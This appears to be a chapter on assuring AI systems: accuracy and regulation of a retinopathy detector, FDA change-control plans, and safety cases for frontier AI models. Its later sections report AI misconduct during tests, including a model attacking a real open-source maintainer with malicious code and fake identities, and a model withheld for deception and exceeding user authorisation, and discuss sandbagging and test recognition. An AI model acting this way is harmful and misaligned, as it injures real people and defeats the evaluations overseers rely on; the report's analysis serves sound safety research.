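Repeating the test on an unchanged eye will probably repeat most mistakes. IDx photographed 24 people ten times each, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. This consistency is good for reliability, but it suggests that two screenings of an unchanged eye would miss more than the 1.6% of cases expected if misses were independent. Screening a year later helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to detect. The trial supports this, since the software found 37 of the 38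 people whose disease threatened their sight.

The trial also had an agreed, though imperfect, way to decide who was ill. Scans of retinal thickness showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, only 6 of whom the specialists had identified from photographs. Counting the cases found by the scans lowers the software's sensitivity slightly, to 85.9%. Still, every participant could have a reference diagnosis within months, whereas nobody can stage a representative sample of catastrophic aircraft failures.

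Patients are also much closer to independent samples than successive video frames are. The trial gave each person one result, based on the worse eye. Under the FDA's rules for this type of device, an analysis may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification. Pai's formula for the airport sign detector treated 12 images of the same sign as independent.

Sensitivity and specificity also carry over to clinics where the disease is more or less common, provided the patients are otherwise similar, but predictive values change. In the trial, 73% of the people the software flagged had the disease. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have it, the figure would be about 48%.

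### Changing the software after approval

The trial tested one locked version of the detector. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. Significant changes generally need another submission. For many devices this is a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the new version is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

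The manufacturer of IDx-DR went through this process when it replaced the algorithm that checks image quality. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* dates the submission to September 2021 and the FDA's clearance to June 2022. The manufacturer tested the new version on stored data from 850 participants in the original trial. Sensitivity and specificity barely changed, and the share of people who received a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. Reusing the trial data made the comparison quick and fair, but each reuse makes the data less independent of the developers' decisions.

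With a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them with the device. If the manufacturer later makes a change exactly as the plan describes, it can release the new version without another submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

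- The **description of modifications** lists each intended change and the performance it should achieve. It also specifies whether the software will update automatically and whether every site will get the same version.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass marks and keeps the test data away from the developers.
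- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

A table links each change to the methods that will support it. This restores a form of traceability, from changes to tests, but it does not trace the model's weights to requirements.

The FDA's current guidance is the August 2025 edition. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise it, an authorised plan still covers only specified changes, which the manufacturer must implement exactly as authorised.

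### A retraining inside the plan and one outside it

Suppose the manufacturer of a retinopathy detector has an authorised plan to reduce false alarms by retraining it on new photographs from the same camera and the same kind of patient. Specificity must improve, and sensitivity may not fall more than 5 percentage points below the original version's. Both are assessed with 95% intervals. The test patients come from clinics that supplied no training data, and a reading centre grades all their photographs. The figures are invented.

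| | Original | Retrained | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 524 of 600 (87.3%) | 518 of 600 (86.3%) | −1.0 (−3.1 to +1.1) |
| Specificity | 895 of 1,000 (89.5%) | 930 of 1,000 (93.0%) | +3.5 (+1.9 to +5.1) |

The intervals are based on the assumption that the two versions disagree about 42 of the people with the disease and 65 of those without it. Both results pass, so the manufacturer can update the instructions, tell users and release the new version.

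If each retrained version were compared only with the one before it and allowed to lose 2 points, five updates could lose 10 points without failing a test. The FDA therefore recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the version just before it.

Suppose the reading centre is too busy, and the manufacturer asks local ophthalmologists to examine the test patients instead. The retrained model and the percentages could be identical, but the manufacturer has not followed its protocol and would need a new submission. The FDA gives a similar example, in which the maker of ventilator software has to change its reference standard. The rule is sensible because sensitivity measured against the ophthalmologists' diagnoses would be a different quantity. Earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite found that ophthalmologists examining patients detected only 33% to 73% of the cases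 defined by the reading centre's scale.

A new medical claim would also fall outside the plan. If the retrained model could recognise glaucoma, the manufacturer would need another submission before advertising this, however good the results were.

The main weakness of these plans is that the manufacturer runs the deciding test itself and the FDA does not review the result before release. If a manufacturer tries 20 retrained models whose true sensitivity is exactly at the limit, and each independently has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Under the guidance, manufacturers should record failures and not release a model that fails, but a good plan would also limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each.

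### How manufacturers use the plans

A published example is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and no patient could appear in both the training and test data. The developers also checked that the new version performed no worse than the earlier one in subgroups.

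*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study that found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Public documents covered the modifications, protocol, impact assessment and user notification for only 72% of these plans.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) reports a much higher share of devices with plans for 2024 alone, 28 of 168. If both counts were right, the other 626 devices would have only 15 plans, so the studies probably selected or counted devices differently. By either count, most devices have no plan. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared iPredict-DR, a newer retinopathy detector, as equivalent to IDx-DR, and the FDA database lists no authorised plan for it.

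### Performance in practice

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026) compared the software with ophthalmologists' examinations. Among patients with usable photographs, the software detected severe retinopathy with 94.4% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity. Every measure fell when the researchers included patients the software could not assess. Ophthalmologists' mistakes may explain some of the remaining disagreements between them and the software, but a clinic still has to plan for unusable photographs.

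An accurate detector can save patients' sight only if the people it flags see a specialist. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) notes that most evidence on AI screening for retinopathy concerns diagnostic accuracy, not patient outcomes. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports the same gap across AI devices generally. The researchers it quotes want the FDA to require manufacturers to register prospective trials in advance for medium- and high-risk AI devices.

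### What aviation and medicine could borrow

Aviation has no real counterpart to the change control plan. Under both FAA and EASA guidance, an applicant has to reassess a retrained model and may have to renegotiate the evidence.

A pre-agreed plan would suit the cruise-altitude adviser well. Collins and the FAA could agree that a retrained network may enter service if its outputs stay within fixed limits of the conventional algorithm's over a dense grid of inputs. The test would take hours, and the FAA could keep the right to inspect the results. For a traffic detector such as PilotEye, the plan would also need new flight encounters, because a retrained network might pass tests on stored footage but miss different aircraft in use. A plan would not help at levels A and B, because nobody has yet agreed what evidence would justify the first version.

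Aviation could also copy how IDx ran its trial. An outside contractor held the software and the results, and ordinary staff operated the equipment. A traffic detector's final test could use ordinary pilots and encounters that the developer did not choose.

Medicine could follow aviation in deriving targets from the harm they should prevent. Abràmoff and colleagues say that the 85% goal reflected regulatory requirements and expected enrolment, but they give no calculation linking it to vision loss. That calculation would need to include how fast the disease progresses, how often patients are screened and how likely the software is to miss the same patient's disease again.

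EASA's demand for complete data would also be useful. Only 12 of the 819 people in the main analysis were Asian, and at the trial's overall rate about three of them would have had the disease. The trial found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but it could hardly have detected one in that group. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the signs of retinopathy are the same in all ethnic groups, which is a reason to expect similar performance but not a measurement of it. A table of the required patient groups and conditions, with a minimum number of cases for each, would have made the gap obvious before the trial began.

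## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

IDx could test its eye-disease detector in a clinical trial because the software performs one task and specialists can check its answers. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot or coding agent, cannot write an operational design domain (ODD) for it because users decide what to do with it. In most countries, no authority has to certify such a model before release.

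Around 2024, developers and government institutes began applying safety cases to general-purpose AI models, partly because no other approach fitted. No committee had agreed objectives for these models like those in DO-178C, but in a safety case the developer can propose the claims as well as the evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how this might work for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Instead of working from a specification, the developer names a few dangerous capabilities as red lines and gives evidence that the model does not cross them.

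Safety cases still fit general-purpose AI models poorly. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying it beforehand. Testers often have no correct answers to compare the model's outputs with, so they argue that the model is no worse than some existing system, which may never have been certified either. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also find that the supplier has changed the model since the tests.

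*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that in older industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they take the system out of service. The first detailed proposals for AI safety cases covered much less, usually one kind of risk and only the decision whether to release the model.

### An inability argument from top to bottom

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) proposed a safety case template for cyberattacks. The template uses an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model cannot cause the harm even without safeguards. This is the simplest kind of argument because the developer does not have to show that the model behaves well or that safeguards work.

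The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. The template breaks this down into smaller claims and lists possible defeaters.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Neither conventional nor novel attacks create an unacceptable risk | For novel attacks: monitoring after release, and procedures for revising the case and taking the model offline | Harm may outpace the response; withdrawing a model is costly for its developer |
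| Risk models | The chosen scenarios include the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Published research, outside review | Governments may keep methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails these tasks could not help in the real scenario | Experiments with people, expert judgement | Evaluators may pick tasks the model does badly; scores may miss how skills combine |
| Test set-up | The tests cover the ways an attacker would use the model | Expert judgement | None listed |
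| Results | The model scored below the threshold | Test results, independent review | None listed |
| Elicitation | Testers drew out the model's full ability, and it hid nothing | Test records, comparison with the best public methods, extra training | Attackers may have better data or methods; extra training may not bring out a hidden ability |

A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. The template details one in which a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as an energy supplier's computers. The attacker has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer has to show that the AI model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years' experience.

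Nobody can run that test on a real power grid, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks. In these, the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. The model can attempt them alone, with occasional human help, or as an assistant to volunteers whose results the testers compare with those of unaided people.

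In a hypothetical example, the first set has 40 exercises. Unaided non-experts solve 15% and apprentices solve 40%. The model, with occasional help, solves 9, or 22.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 38%. The developer can just barely claim that the model is below the apprentice level, because the top of the interval is only slightly under 40%.

If the second set gives a similar result, the argument follows the table from bottom to top. The tasks represent the real scenario, so the model cannot help a non-expert attack infrastructure. This scenario is among the easiest, so the model probably cannot help with harder ones either. Monitoring addresses novel attacks, and the cyber risk is therefore acceptable.

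The argument from easy scenarios to hard ones assumes that models struggle with the same things as people, which is doubtful for systems that learn so differently. The list of attacks is also complete only by definition, because every attack that isn't conventional counts as novel, including any the developers failed to think of. The developers have no test showing that the model is unable to carry out those unforeseen attacks, and promise only to watch for them and respond.

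Another gap is that the definition of uplift counts only a move to a higher level of skill, so a model that lets a non-expert attack a hundred targets instead of one would count as giving no uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and want later versions to count the volume of attacks as well.

### Abilities that the tests miss

A model can score low on a test because it is weak or because the testers failed to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. Good elicitation involves giving the model tools such as a web browser and writing software that lets it work in many steps. Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on worked examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until more effort brings little improvement.

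Better tools might raise the score in the example from 9 exercises to 18 without any change to the model's weights. That is 45%, which is above the apprentice level. How hard testers should try to raise the score depends on the attacker. A moderate effort may be enough if the attacker is a non-expert with $1,000, but a state may own a private database of software weaknesses that no evaluator can train on. The proposed remedy is a cautious threshold. If the developer had set it at 25% instead of 40%, a score of 22.5% on 40 exercises would be too uncertain to pass.

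Elicitation methods also keep improving after release, so an inability claim can become false even if the model doesn't change. The developer can then revise the case and withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall an open model that thousands of people have copied.

Proxy tasks can mislead even if elicitation is perfect. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model did about as well as other recent models on individual cyber tasks but stood out for its ability to chain them into multi-step attacks. A threshold based on separate exercises could have missed this. The template had listed the problem as a defeater but gave no way to measure it.

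### When the model is able

Progress since 2024 has made the top claim false for some models, however well the developer tests them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. By December 2025, OpenAI had started to plan as though new models could pose a high risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). By August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

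The developer of such a model cannot use the cyber template. Inability arguments still work for weaker models and for capabilities that even the strongest models lack, but each new generation lacks fewer capabilities, so these arguments are best treated as temporary. Once they no longer apply, developers have to show either that safeguards hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. The second option requires evidence about what a model *will* do, which is harder to get from tests than evidence about what it can do.

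### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This can undermine an inability argument if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly so that testers underrate it. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this. Fine-tuning gives some protection, because a model has difficulty hiding a skill that training rewards it for showing. It can fail, however, if the worked examples are poorly suited to the model.

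In July 2026, AISI discovered unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its model tests. This problem differs from the usual worry about behavioural claims, which is that a model acts well only because it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they could do in the wrong hands. Its technical report, as quoted by Willison, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed.

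iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real. The model still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) looked for the cause. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

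The edits did not lower the attack rate. When the researchers asked, the model often agreed that an attack would do harm, yet it attacked when they let it continue. It mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic had found biased reasoning by its models in earlier incidents.

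Replaying the same situation with one fact changed gives better evidence than many earlier tests of misbehaviour because it supplies a control. In July 2025, AISI researchers complained that studies of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, often relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions (Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the dispute).

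The results weaken any safety case that relies on good behaviour, because telling a model that the situation is real may not make it act as though it were, and its answer to a question about harm may not predict its actions. They do not directly undermine inability arguments, since Mythos 5 tried too hard rather than too little. The Indian Express reports that AISI found the same unsanctioned behaviour in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in similar scenarios. However, the study covers only cyber tests, and models might act differently if they know that they are in a simulation. AISI also says that written reasoning alone cannot establish why the model acted as it did.

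Clean results are also weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Suppose a developer has 1,000 independent test runs with no misconduct. By the $3/p$ rule, these runs support an upper limit of 0.3% on the misconduct rate, with 95% confidence. If the model recognised the test in 900 of them, and might have acted differently otherwise, only 100 runs are informative and the limit rises to 3%. The developer would also need a reliable way to identify those 100 runs.

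### Putting a number on confidence

The template treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later authors could give each claim a probability and carry the probabilities up through the argument. The table shows this for the cyber template, again with invented figures.

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The risk models include the easiest scenarios | 95% |
| The proxy tasks represent the real scenario | 90% |
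| The scores for non-experts and apprentices are right | 90% |
| Testers drew out the model's full ability | 90% |
| The model did not hide any ability | 98% |
| Testers ran and read the tests correctly | 99% |
| Monitoring will catch novel attacks in time | 90% |

The argument needs all seven claims. If they are independent, the confidence in the whole argument is the product:

$$0.95 \times 0.90^4 \times 0.98 \times 0.99 \approx 0.60$$

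So the case is only about 60% certain as a whole, even though every claim in it is at least 90% certain. The calculation also shows which work would help most. Raising confidence in elicitation from 90% to 99% would bring the total to 67%, while removing all doubt about sandbagging would bring it only to 62%.

Assuming independence is as questionable here as it was for the airport signs. One team under one deadline may have chosen the tasks, measured the human scores and done the elicitation, so these claims could fail together. Without that assumption, the probability that all the claims hold, calculated from the same figures, could be anywhere from 52%, if no two claims fail together, to 90%, if the failures overlap as much as possible.

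A more basic objection is that the input probabilities are guesses. An engineer can check a brake valve's failure rate against records of many valves, but no record of past AI safety cases shows how often claims rated 90% likely to be true were in fact true.

The total is also easy to misread because it is the probability that the argument is sound, not the probability that the model is safe. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails. If it had a 50% chance of being harmless whenever the argument failed, confidence in its safety would be 80%, but that 50% is also a guess.

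The method can also reward vagueness. An author who merges the seven claims into two broad ones, each rated at 90%, gets 81% without doing more work. Claims that nobody thought of don't lower the total, and Goemans and colleagues regard this incompleteness as perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases.

They also refuse to put a number on the top claim because, in their view, connecting test results to a numerical risk threshold would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. Their two positions are compatible, because 60% confidence that a risk is acceptable is different from an accident rate. The confidence figures are useful for comparing the doubts within one case, but they would make a poor threshold for release because nobody has agreed how much confidence a release should require.

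### Safety cases at OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI now requires safety cases for some of its work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

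OpenAI's guidelines cover how training discourages misbehaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover deployment.

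The review procedure includes the independent challenge that critics of safety cases have asked for, although a colleague provides it. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another member of the team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

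*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed a link to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, when the company is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies more on containment and monitoring. OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case, so outsiders cannot check one against its evidence as they can with SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system.

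Other developers have mostly published frameworks. Goemans and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed interest in safety cases. METR, an independent evaluator, compared three developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three policies included tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, conditions for halting development or deployment, and an intention to explore outside oversight.

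A framework of this kind resembles a certification plan more than a safety case. It sets out how the developer will judge future models but contains no argument that any particular model is safe. Unlike a certification plan, it does not need an authority's agreement, and the developer can change it.

### What California and New York make public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made these voluntary frameworks a legal duty. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek penalties from a large developer that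 fails to follow its own framework.

OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal use, where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the document applies relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to legal requirements, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

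New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

Neither law requires a safety case. Under both, readers can learn how a developer plans to judge its models, and under California's they can also read a summary of the developer's conclusions. The developer can keep the steps between the plan and the conclusions private, such as the choice of proxy tasks and the effort spent on elicitation, and the cyber template is weakest at those steps.

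### Who can reject the argument

The people with the clearest power to reject a frontier safety case work for the developer. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found more deception and a tendency to exceed what users had authorised. But the company also decides what counts as failure and bears the cost of a delay.

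Outside reviewers can see more than they used to. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may get access to training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine four claims that could come straight from a safety case:

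- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish its conclusions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. The published terms do not appear to let any of the four organisations stop a training run or a release.

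Government institutes are in a similar position. AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI, its American counterpart, be required to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not "approve or block deployments" (quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Lee and colleagues go further, proposing that government bodies or accredited third parties check each safety case before approval, and that a registry keep the verified versions for oversight organisations to compare.

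Governments can still stop a model by other means. Kumari reports that in June 2026 the United States used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. The government cited national security and did not have to find fault with a safety case. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.
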